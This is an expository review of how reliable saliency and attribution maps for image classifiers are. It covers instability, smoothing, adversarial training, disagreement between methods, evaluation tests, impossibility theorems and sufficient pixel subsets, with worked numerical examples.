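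Networks trained on different images can disagree about most of the top-ranked pixels. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. For gradient saliency, the overlap between the networks' top 500 pixels was 0.061 (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set), or about 57 shared pixels. Unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 image would share about 5.

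Averaging the maps of several networks reduces the noise by a factor equal to the square root of the number of networks. Woerl and colleagues calculate that averaging 30 networks improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold, and averaging 50 improves it about sevenfold. With 50 networks, a ratio of 0.59 would rise to about 4.2, and the averaged maps from two separate groups of 50 should then have a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

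The average of the gradients is also the exact gradient of the average class score, so the averaged map correctly describes a combined model of all 50 networks, but it does not describe any one of them. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging for researchers who use networks to learn about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample predict a patient's outcome. Someone who wants to know why a particular network made a mistake needs that network's own map, including any parts of it that are due to chance.

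### Who is right about the source

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the instability comes from the network. Gradient saliency measures the network's response to tiny changes at one specific image, and it does so correctly both before and after an attack ("it's doing what it is supposed to do"). If the two maps differ, the network's sensitivity must have changed. Kiourti and colleagues object that a robustness test should reveal the weaknesses of the attribution method, not those of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could separate the two, because every test they could think of mixed up errors in the method with errors in the network and side effects of altering the image.

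The two-pixel example supports part of each view. The gradients (2, 1) and (1, 2) are both exact, so the reversal comes from the network. Occlusion and SHAP also change their top pixel, so the reversal is not peculiar to gradients. But the class score changes by only 2%, and occlusion shows that the two pixels contribute almost equally on both sides of the kink. The gradient's two-to-one lead is correct for tiny changes in pixel values, but it overstates the difference in how much the pixels contribute.

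### Comparing only images with similar outputs

Kiourti and colleagues tried to separate the two causes experimentally. They argue that visually similar images may not be similar to the network. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. Their test therefore compares the map of $x$ only with the maps of nearby images $\tilde{x}$ that have a similar class score:

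$$|S_c(x) - S_c(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \qquad \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert \le \rho$$

They define output similarity-based robustness as the average distance between the map of $x$ and these other maps. They measured it for eight attribution methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained one network well and stopped training another after one or two passes through the data. On the X-rays, the two networks had accuracies of 94.5% and 76.5%.

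The new measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for the good and the bad network on every dataset. But an older measure, which uses nearby training images instead, ranked integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one on CIFAR-10. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that their measure reflects the attribution method rather than the quality of the network.

A consistent order is weak evidence for that conclusion. Methods with small scores do better on this measure, as they do on other distances between maps. The condition on the output is also loose. The published examples allow the class score to change by up to 5, which can change the odds of that class against another about 150-fold.

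Even a strict condition would not remove the instability that comes from the network. In the two-pixel example, the images (0.51, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.51) both have a class score of exactly 1.50, but their gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The measure would count this reversal against gradient saliency, although a kink in the network causes it.

Dombrowski and colleagues found the same effect in full-sized networks. They altered photographs so that the map would match one chosen in advance while the network's outputs stayed nearly constant. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and made another photograph's map spell out that it had been manipulated. The technique worked on six attribution methods, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

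### SmoothGrad as a remedy

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, so near a kink it includes gradients from both sides. At (0.51, 0.50), noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 gives pixel $a$ a higher value than pixel $b$ in about 52% of copies, so their average scores are 1.52 and 1.48. At (0.49, 0.50), the scores are 1.48 and 1.52. The top pixel still changes, but the map now shows that the two pixels are nearly tied.

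With a limited number of copies, chance can determine which pixel ranks first in this tie. If SmoothGrad uses 50 copies at (0.51, 0.50), pixel $b$ will rank first in about a third of runs. Modest noise also doesn't fix saturation. In the example with $f(x)$ at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would almost never move the input to the sloping part of the curve, so the score would stay close to zero.

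Smoothing helped against the attacks of Dombrowski and colleagues. Both SmoothGrad and softplus with a low $\beta$ recovered maps close to the originals, and both were harder to attack directly than the unsmoothed methods. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a one-layer network, softplus gives the same result as averaging over a particular kind of noise. Softplus also takes less compute than SmoothGrad, because it needs one pass through the network instead of one for every noisy copy.

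Smoothing also made Ye and Farnia's two ResNet50 networks agree more. The overlap of their top-500 sets doubled from 0.061 to 0.122, but they still shared only about 109 of 500 pixels. Ye and Farnia prove that the smoothed map differs from the original gradient by at most an amount proportional to the noise. They call this difference a loss of fidelity, but near a kink some difference may be an improvement, since the original gradient exaggerates the winner's lead.

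Kiourti and colleagues use "fidelity" differently, to mean how well the scores of a group of pixels predict the drop in the class score when those pixels are removed. SmoothGrad had the lowest fidelity in their tests, although it was the second most robust method. This is stronger evidence that smoothing has a drawback, because this measure compares the map with the network's behaviour rather than with another map.

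*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) compared smoothing with changes to training. The table shows the percentage of the top-k set that remained after designed changes to the image. TRADES is a form of adversarial training. IG-NORM and IGR also train the network to keep its attribution maps steady.

| Training | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated gradients | Smoothed integrated gradients |
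|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.5 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 53.0 |
| TRADES | 64.5 | 60.8 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| IG-NORM | 65.8 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 67.3 |
| IGR | 83.5 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 84.6 |

Smoothing helped a little on the standard network and slightly reduced the overlap on two of the others. Changing the training had a much larger effect, which suggests that most of the instability in these attacks came from the network.

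Wang and Kong also prove a guarantee about the cosine similarity between smoothed maps, but such a guarantee can hold even when the top pixel changes. For example, the maps (1.52, 1.48) and (1.48, 1.52) have a cosine similarity of 0.9996 but different top pixels.

### Adversarial training as a remedy

Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error and trains the network on the altered image. It is meant to make predictions robust, but it also affects gradient maps. Findings conflict on how it affects the maps' stability.

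Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more similar to each other when the researchers added noise to the images. However, the gradient maps became less stable on all three datasets as measured by relative output stability, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 2.33 to 2.55.

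The two results may be compatible, because relative output stability compares the change in the map with the change in the network's outputs, and adversarial training is meant to make the outputs change less. Suppose noise changes the map by 10% and the outputs by 5%, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 6% and 2%, the ratio rises to 3, although the map is steadier. The overlap figures of Wang and Kong are more relevant to whether the top pixel stays the same after a small change to the image, and adversarial training does better on them.

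Bhusal and colleagues improved relative output stability by blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. For gradient saliency on ImageNette, the score (lower is more stable) was 2.74 with ordinary training, 2.88 with adversarial training, and 2.77 with adversarial training plus the blur. In a survey of 65 graduate students, maps from the blurred networks received the highest trust ratings, though only slightly above those from plain adversarial training (3.14 against 3.08 out of 5).

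Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the nearest point they could find where the prediction changes. On ImageNet, the distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for a standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for adversarially trained ones. This suggests that an adversarially trained network's gradient is more informative about what would change its prediction. Part of the drop may occur simply because adversarial training also makes gradients smaller.

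That shrinkage is central to the theory that Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) propose in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They study two-layer ReLU networks under a close relative of adversarial training that limits the change to each pixel. As the networks and training sets grow and the permitted change shrinks, training favours accurate classifiers whose derivatives have a small total size. Such classifiers tend to have many derivatives close to zero, which explains why the maps highlight fewer pixels.

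A map with few highlighted pixels can still be unstable. Suppose the class score is $S = \max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the brightnesses of two pixels. The gradient is (1, 0) when $a$ is larger and (0, 1) when $b$ is larger. Each map highlights only one pixel, but when $a$ and $b are nearly equal, a tiny change in brightness can change which pixel that is.

Adversarial training also cannot repair the map of a network already in use, because it produces a different network. The new network is often less accurate on ordinary images. In experiments by Bhusal and colleagues, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette.

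## Whether different attribution methods pick the same pixel

Attribution maps can have different top pixels even when each map is perfectly stable. For example, let the class score be a weighted sum of two pixels, $S = 3a + 2b$, with values $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.9$. This function has no kinks or saturation, so every method computes its scores exactly.

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Top pixel by size | Question |
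|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 3 | 2 | $a$ | Which pixel moves the class score more if both change by the same small amount? |
| Gradient times input | 0.6 | 1.8 | $b$ | Which pixel moves it more if it turns black? |
| Integrated gradients from white | −2.4 | −0.2 | $a$ | Which pixel moves it more if it turns white? |

Pixel $a$ has the larger weight, but it is already dark, so blackening it changes little. All three rankings are right, because "matters most" can mean any of the three things they measure.

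### How the reference image decides the winner

For a weighted sum, integrated gradients gives each pixel its weight times the difference between its value and the reference value. With a uniform grey reference image of brightness $r$, the scores of $a$ and $b$ have sizes $3|0.2 - r|$ and $2|0.9 - r|$, which are equal at $r = 0.48$. Pixel $b$ ranks first with any darker reference and $a$ with any lighter one, even though the network, image and method stay the same.

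People do not always choose the reference deliberately. Software usually rescales pixel values before passing them to a network, so a value of zero may mean black, white or the average colour of the training images. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* by comparing two networks for handwritten digits that always gave the same output for the same picture. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took the same values shifted to run from −1 to 0, with its constant terms adjusted to cancel the shift.

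We can do the same with the weighted sum. Subtracting 1 from both pixels gives $a' = -0.8$ and $b' = -0.1$, and the adjusted network computes $S = 3a' + 2b' + 5$. Its class score is still 2.4.

| Method | Scores with values from 0 to 1 | Scores with values from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.6 and 1.8 | −2.4 and −0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zeros | 0.6 and 1.8 | −2.4 and −0.2 |
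| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.6 and 1.8 | 0.6 and 1.8 |

Kindermans and colleagues found this pattern in their networks. Gradient saliency and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks, while gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients gave the same maps when the reference was the same picture for both networks, but not when it was only the same numbers. The difference does not contradict the implementation invariance of integrated gradients, because the two networks receive different numbers and so compute different functions.

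For gradient times input, a large enough shift at any pixel with a nonzero derivative will make that pixel rank first.

### Settings within one method

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the settings of single methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. For one picture of a burning match, they ran four methods with three settings each and got twelve different maps. LIME's map changed when they changed only the random seed. The area that occlusion highlighted around the flame grew with the size of the patch.

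Patch size can also change the top position. Suppose five pixels in a row contribute 5, 0, 3, 3 and 3 to the class score. A patch one pixel wide causes the largest drop when it covers the first pixel. A patch three pixels wide causes a drop of 8 at the left end and 9 at the right end, so the top position moves to the right end.

Another method they tested, Meaningful Perturbation, searches for the smallest area that must be blurred to bring the class score close to zero. Its maps depended strongly on the blur radius and the number of search steps. The maps of adversarially trained networks were much less sensitive to such settings. With SmoothGrad, for instance, increasing the number of noisy copies from 50 to 800 changed the map of an ordinary ResNet-50 over five times as much as the map of an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

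Bansal and colleagues add that accuracy scores averaged over a whole dataset hide this sensitivity. Changing a setting can leave the average unchanged by improving some maps and worsening others, even though the maps for individual photographs change.

They also give a reason to be careful about agreement between maps. As they increased the number of noisy copies, SmoothGrad's maps for the ordinary network came to look more like the adversarially trained network's plain gradient maps, with structural similarity rising up to 1.4-fold. The two networks have different accuracies (76% and 56%), so smoothing can make maps resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with what either network uses.

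### How much the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Twenty-one said the set of top features was the most critical information they relied on, and they typically looked at the top five to ten.

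When the team measured the disagreement on a dataset about reoffending with only seven features, the methods fell into two groups. Gradient saliency agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but agreement between the groups was poor. The methods divide the same way on the weighted sum $3a + 2b$. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both give scores of 3 and 2, while integrated gradients from black and gradient times input both give 0.6 and 1.8. Much of the disagreement the team found may therefore arise because the methods measure different things.

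For these seven features, two methods placed the same feature in a smaller share of the top-k positions as k grew. The methods thus matched better near the top of the ranking than further down, which is mildly encouraging for identifying a single most important feature. Counting shared features regardless of position is a weak test of agreement on such a short list, since any two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three.

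Krishna and colleagues compared attribution methods on news sentences, where each word is a feature, using each method's top 11 words, a quarter of an average sentence. Gradient saliency and gradient times input shared 61% of these words, while unrelated rankings would share about 25%. But for most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions held the same word in both rankings.

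Photographs gave the most extreme results. Krishna and colleagues applied the methods to ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs and found a correlation of 0.001 between the pixel rankings of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They did not compute top-k overlap for individual pixels because they considered it meaningless. The two methods could still share a top pixel, but a near-zero correlation over 50,000 pixels gives no reason to expect it.

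LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions of the same photographs with a rank correlation of 0.90, and their top regions overlapped by 95%. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely the image is divided, but their comparison cannot establish this because it changes the methods as well as the units. LIME and KernelSHAP work in nearly the same way, so they should agree more than most pairs of methods. The regions also came from hand-drawn object outlines, which usually divide a photograph into only a few pieces.

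*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compared the pixel scores of a larger group of methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average correlation between two methods' maps was 0.48 on ResNet-50 and 0.22 on the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it appeared, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing an explanation because it fits intuition is a poor way to discover that a network relies on something unexpected.

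Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead describes a way to train the model itself so that attribution methods agree more. This may be useful to someone building a new model, but the owner of an existing network can't use it to decide which of two maps to believe.

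### Combining several maps

If each map were a noisy copy of one true ranking, combining the maps should produce a ranking closer to the true one. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten attribution methods in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*. They averaged each map over 14-by-14-pixel patches, ranked the patches and merged the ten rankings with voting rules. They then covered the top 20 patches, about 8% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, and measured the network's remaining accuracy.

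The choice of voting rule can change which patch comes first. Suppose two maps rank four patches A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. Patch A has the most first places, but B wins under the Borda count. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four ranks, B gets 7 points and A gets 6.

Covering the patches chosen by the best single method reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.34 (lower is better). Averaging all ten maps gave 0.37, and the four voting rules gave 0.35 to 0.39. Combining the maps was therefore no better than using the best method alone, and usually worse.

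The voting rules did better after Xu and colleagues filtered the maps. The theory behind the rules assumes that a ranking $\pi$ becomes exponentially less likely the further it lies from the true ranking $\pi^*$:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the rankings and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the probability falls. Xu and colleagues kept only the best-performing maps, choosing how many to keep so that the observed distances fit this pattern. The accuracy after covering fell to between 0.30 and 0.32. On a second measure, which tracks changes in individual predictions, the best single method still beat all four filtered combinations on ImageNet (0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43, lower is better).

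Since nobody knows the true ranking, they had to use the combined ranking in its place, which makes the check partly circular. They also acknowledge that a true ranking may not exist. In the weighted sum, gradient saliency and gradient times input measure different quantities, so they are not noisy estimates of a single ranking. A vote between them would pick a pixel but leave unclear in what sense it is the most important.

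### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers usually decide between methods by running the deletion and insertion tests on their maps. The deletion test blackens pixels from the highest-ranked down, and a low average class probability is good because it means the evidence for the class disappeared quickly. The insertion test starts with a black or heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high average is good.

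The deletion test can be applied to the weighted sum by using the class score in place of a probability. Deleting $b$ and then $a$ lowers the score from 2.4 to 0.6 and then to 0, while deleting $a$ first lowers it to 1.8 and then to 0. Gradient times input therefore does better on this test, because it estimates the effect of turning a pixel black, which is what deletion measures. Gradient saliency, which estimates the effect of a small change, would do better on a test that brightened each pixel by 0.01 and looked for the largest effect, since brightening $a$ changes the score by 0.03 and brightening $b$ changes it by 0.02.

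Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found something similar in a trained network. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs and compared four attribution methods and a simple edge detector. Gradient times input ranked first when they replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours. The average colour had the value zero in their network, so replacing pixels with it measured almost exactly what gradient times input estimates.

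Reversing the order of removal nearly reversed the result. When the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, the probability should stay high for longer if the map is good. By that standard, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, did best, and gradient times input did worst. The edge detector does well because it gives its lowest scores to large areas of even colour, and removing these lowers the probability only slightly.

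They also checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order across photographs. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for a test that removed 100 pixels, and the same test scored 0.29 after removing 20. The tests were therefore least consistent when they removed only the highest-ranked pixels. A method that does best on average may still give a worse map than another method for a particular image.

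Tomsett and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to the question of a single pixel. They changed one pixel at a time and correlated the effect with the pixel's score. The average correlation was close to zero for every method. However, they chose 100 pixel positions at random, so this result covers ordinary pixels much more than top-scoring ones. They also studied only one small network, and they present their findings as proof that such tests can fail, without saying how often they do.

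### Replacing black pixels with tiny changes

One suspected cause of these failures is distribution shift: a photograph with many blacked-out pixels is unlike the images the network was trained on. The network may classify the blacked-out areas as an object, which makes its class probability rise and fall as more pixels are removed. A low probability might mean that the top pixels mattered, or only that the photograph no longer resembles the training images.

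Nieradzik and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't turn pixels black. They change every colour value by one brightness step out of 255, in whichever direction lowers the probability of the class. Then they restore the original values, starting with the highest-ranked pixel, and measure how fast the probability recovers. They compared 14 attribution methods, an edge detector and a map of random scores on three datasets and five networks. The table shows some of the averages.

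| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion into a blurred image (higher is better) | One-step changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.295 | 0.707 | 0.562 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.293 | 0.638 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.295 | 0.712 | 0.488 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.310 | 0.786 | 0.477 |
| Edge detector | 0.332 | 0.564 | 0.315 |
| Random scores | 0.302 | 0.528 | 0.281 |

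Random scores beat Grad-CAM on the deletion test. Deletion ranked the random map last in only 2 of the 15 combinations of dataset and network, insertion into a blurred image did so in 12, and the new test did so in all 15. The new test's curves were also smoother, with the probability rising or holding steady in 97% of the steps, compared with about 65% for the older tests.

The new test's preferred method is less informative than it seems. For a small change, restoring pixel $i$ raises the probability $p$ by about

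$$\varepsilon\left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step. The ideal order for this test is therefore the order of the gradient's absolute values, which is gradient saliency. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method available, with plain gradients close behind, but methods based on the local gradient had a built-in advantage. The test repairs the distribution shift by asking about tiny changes, and someone who wants to know what happens when part of the image disappears needs a different test.

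### A benchmark with 20 measures

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the tests agree with one another. Its benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 attribution methods and 20 measures to photographs, satellite images, retina scans and three-dimensional data. Eleven of the measures concern faithfulness, six concern stability and three concern how concise a map is. The table gives some of the faithfulness ranks for two-dimensional images, from 1 (best) to 17. Sufficiency measures whether images with similar maps get the same prediction.

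| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Sufficiency | Average over all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4.8 |
| GradientSHAP | 4 | 1 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 5 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Attention with relevance propagation | 6 | 4 | 17 | 7.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 12 | 11 | 12 | 8.0 |
| Gradient saliency | 9 | 15 | 6 | 10.7 |

Depending on the measure, integrated gradients is the most faithful method or one of the least faithful. The attention method's rank varies even more, from first on three of the 11 measures to 16th or 17th on three others. A researcher who reports only one or two measures can therefore make very different methods look best, depending on which they choose.

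Klein and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. On average they did in 44% of cases, ranging from none for occlusion to all for GradientSHAP.

Klein and colleagues recommend GradientSHAP overall, which they call Expected Gradients. It averages integrated gradients over many reference images, so the result depends less on any single one. However, no method ranked high on every criterion and type of data, and on two-dimensional images GradientSHAP came last on all three measures of conciseness. Gradient saliency, which came second in the one-step test of Nieradzik and colleagues, has one of the worst average ranks in their study. Klein and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness. The two studies appeared in the same year, and their recommendations are nearly opposite, as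 one would expect if scores on their measures depend on different properties.

### What no map of a certain kind can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem implying that the problem isn't only the choice of test. The theorem applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the reference (or the average output over several references). It is linear if, when the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, every pixel gets the score it would get on its own.

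A single pixel shows the idea. Let its value be 1 and the reference value 0, and compare two networks:

- Network 1 has the output $0.5x$, which rises steadily from 0 to 0.5.
- Network 2 rises from 0 to 0.6 at $x = 0.9$, then falls to 0.5 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling.

With only one pixel, completeness fixes its score at the total difference, which is 0.5 for both networks. Yet slightly brightening the pixel raises network 1's output and lowers network 2's. If both networks also have a second input pixel that adds a fixed 0.3, the first pixel ranks top in both maps, but its rank doesn't show whether brightening or darkening it would raise the output.

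By the theorem, such pairs exist for any image, any pixel and any two kinds of behaviour near the image that someone might want to tell apart. For any rule that uses the map to decide between the two kinds of network, the worst-case rates of correct answers for each kind add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves by being right half the time for each.

The proof assumes that pixel values can vary continuously around the image and that the reference lies outside the range of changes being considered. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with almost any behaviour further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but weighted sums do not, so the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which correctly detects whether the output responds to a pixel as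 long as the changes are small enough.

This result concerns the worst case, and training might never produce such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on images of digits and clothing and on CIFAR-10 photographs, treating each pixel as a feature. They tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising a pixel's value by up to 10% of its range would raise the output more than lowering it would, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. On these images, all the methods they tried, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, did about as well as random guessing. On simple tables of data, the gradient-based methods and LIME sometimes did much better.

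These experiments sampled only 10 pixels per test. Even the smallest images had 784 pixels, so the sample rarely included the top pixel, and the highest scores may be more reliable than typical ones.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions that contain a group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores given to whole groups, which supports reading regions of an image.

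### Choosing a method for a stated task

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that explanation is hopeless. Their reply is to state the task precisely and then query the network about it directly. To find out whether the output depends on a pixel, one can set the pixel to $n$ random values within a chosen range $\delta$ and see whether the output changes by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. This test gives no false alarms. If the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in the pixel, the test detects a real dependence with a probability of at least

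$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For a threshold of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and $L = 1$, five runs of the network detect the dependence 92% of the time. Testing every pixel of a 224 by 224 image separately this way would take about 250,000 runs. The number of runs rises much faster when pixels can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting the dependence more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs for a group of 10 pixels, such as part of a watermark.

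## Whether there is one most important pixel or edge to find

When pixels act together, it is hard to find out what a network depends on. There may also be no single most important pixel, because several pixels may do the same job equally well.

### Two pixels, two networks

Suppose an image has two pixels, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white), and both are white. Two networks each give this image a class score of 1. The first computes the score as $\max(x_1, x_2)$, so one white pixel is enough to get a 1. The second computes it as $\min(x_1, x_2)$, so both pixels must be white.

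| | Either pixel is enough (max) | The network needs both (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the full image | 1 | 1 |
| Score after one pixel turns black | 1 | 0 |
| Score after both turn black | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, each pixel | 0 | 1 |
| Exact SHAP, each pixel | 1/2 | 1/2 |

SHAP averages over the two possible orders of uncovering the pixels. In the max network, the first pixel uncovered raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the min network, the score rises to 1 only when the second pixel is uncovered. Each pixel therefore gets a SHAP score of 0.5 in both networks, so these scores can't be used to tell the networks apart. Occlusion gives different scores for the two networks, but for the max network it suggests that neither pixel matters, even though the network's score falls to 0 when both turn black.

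Neither pixel is more important than the other in either network. If software reports a top pixel here, its tie-breaking rule chose it.

Gradient-based methods differ in the same way. For black and white pixels, the smooth formulas $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ give the same results as the maximum and the minimum. Gradient saliency scores both pixels 0 with the first formula and 1 with the second, as occlusion does. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel 1/2 with both formulas, as SHAP does.

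Even a clear lead can be ambiguous. Add a third white pixel and compare these two networks:

$$\max\big(x_1, \min(x_2, x_3)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min\big(x_1, \max(x_2, x_3)\big)$$

Exact SHAP gives the three pixels values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in both networks, so pixel 1 ranks first. Blackening pixel 1 leaves the first network's score unchanged, because the other two pixels together are enough to maintain it, but reduces the second network's score to zero.

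### Small sets that are enough

One way to bring out the difference is to look for sets of pixels instead of scoring each pixel. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features $T$ that keeps the model's output $f$ at or above a chosen threshold $\tau$ when a neutral value masks everything else:

$$f(x_T) \ge \tau$$

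Their algorithm finds such sets in three steps:

1. Mask the features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least, until none is left.
2. Restore them in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features form the first set.
3. Put that set aside and repeat with the remaining features, until these can no longer reach the threshold.

For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ the algorithm returns two sets of one pixel each, and for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ it returns one set containing both pixels. Carter and colleagues show that the same holds for larger functions of these two types. In a real example, a network classified a beer review as positive about the aroma, and the algorithm found three separate groups of words that were each enough for that classification.

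Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. On CIFAR-10, networks stayed at least 99% confident with fewer than 5% of the pixels on average, or about 50 of 1,024. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed about 9% of the pixels, which is still thousands, to stay 90% confident.

People often could not make sense of the sets. Four volunteers who saw only 5% of the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs named the right class 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels traced the plate and the table behind it.

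These sets were not unique, even for one network. With ResNet20, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom border because of how the algorithm broke ties. A faster, gradient-based version of the search picked different pixels on CIFAR-10. Both choices were valid, since each set was enough when tested on the network.

The sets also failed to carry over to a retrained copy of the network. Carter and colleagues kept the 5% of pixels that one ResNet18 found most useful, and that network classified 94.8% of the reduced images correctly. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random start, classified 25.8% correctly. But new networks trained entirely on such reduced images reached about 95% accuracy, so the pixels carried information about the class. CIFAR-10 photographs seem to contain several sets of useful clues, with different networks learning to use different sets.

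Distribution shift is a concern here too, because the search masks 95% of each photograph. On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the reduced images than the full ones, so the search may partly find patterns that a network overreacts to.

### Several regions in one photograph

A network classifying real photographs can behave like the two-pixel max network. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that a small patch was sometimes enough for a network to recognise an object, but that removing the same patch did not lower its confidence. The network could still recognise the object from something elsewhere in the image.

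Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, systematically searched for such alternatives. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 patches and looked for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. In a photograph of a goldfinch, they found three different regions that were each sufficient. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient group of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image.

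It is less clear how many photographs have two or more separate regions. Shitole and colleagues list shares of only 11% to 18%, depending on the search, with most photographs having just one region. But they also report an average of 1.6 to 1.9 regions per image. For one search, they give two as the most common number of regions but also state that 79% of the images have only one, and these cannot both be right.

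Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, found far more explanations. Their tool, MultEX, does not depend on a fixed grid. It first estimates how much each pixel contributes to the classification, then moves a circular "searchlight" over the image and shows the network only what lies inside. If the network still gives the original class, the tool trims the circle to the pixels the network needs. The researchers compared MultEX with the search of Shitole and colleagues on 3,923 ImageNet photographs.

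| Search | Network | Condition | Images with two or more separate regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shitole and colleagues, own results | VGG | 90% of original confidence | 11% to 18% |
| The same method, run by Chockler and colleagues | ResNet50 | 90% of original confidence | 30% |
| MultEX | ResNet50 | 90% of original confidence and the same top class | 48% |
| MultEX | ResNet50 | The same top class only | 92% |

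The last two rows differ only in how confident the network must remain. Nearly every photograph has several regions if a region counts whenever the network still ranks the original class first, and about half do if the network must stay almost as confident as before. All these figures are lower limits in one respect, since a better search could find more regions.

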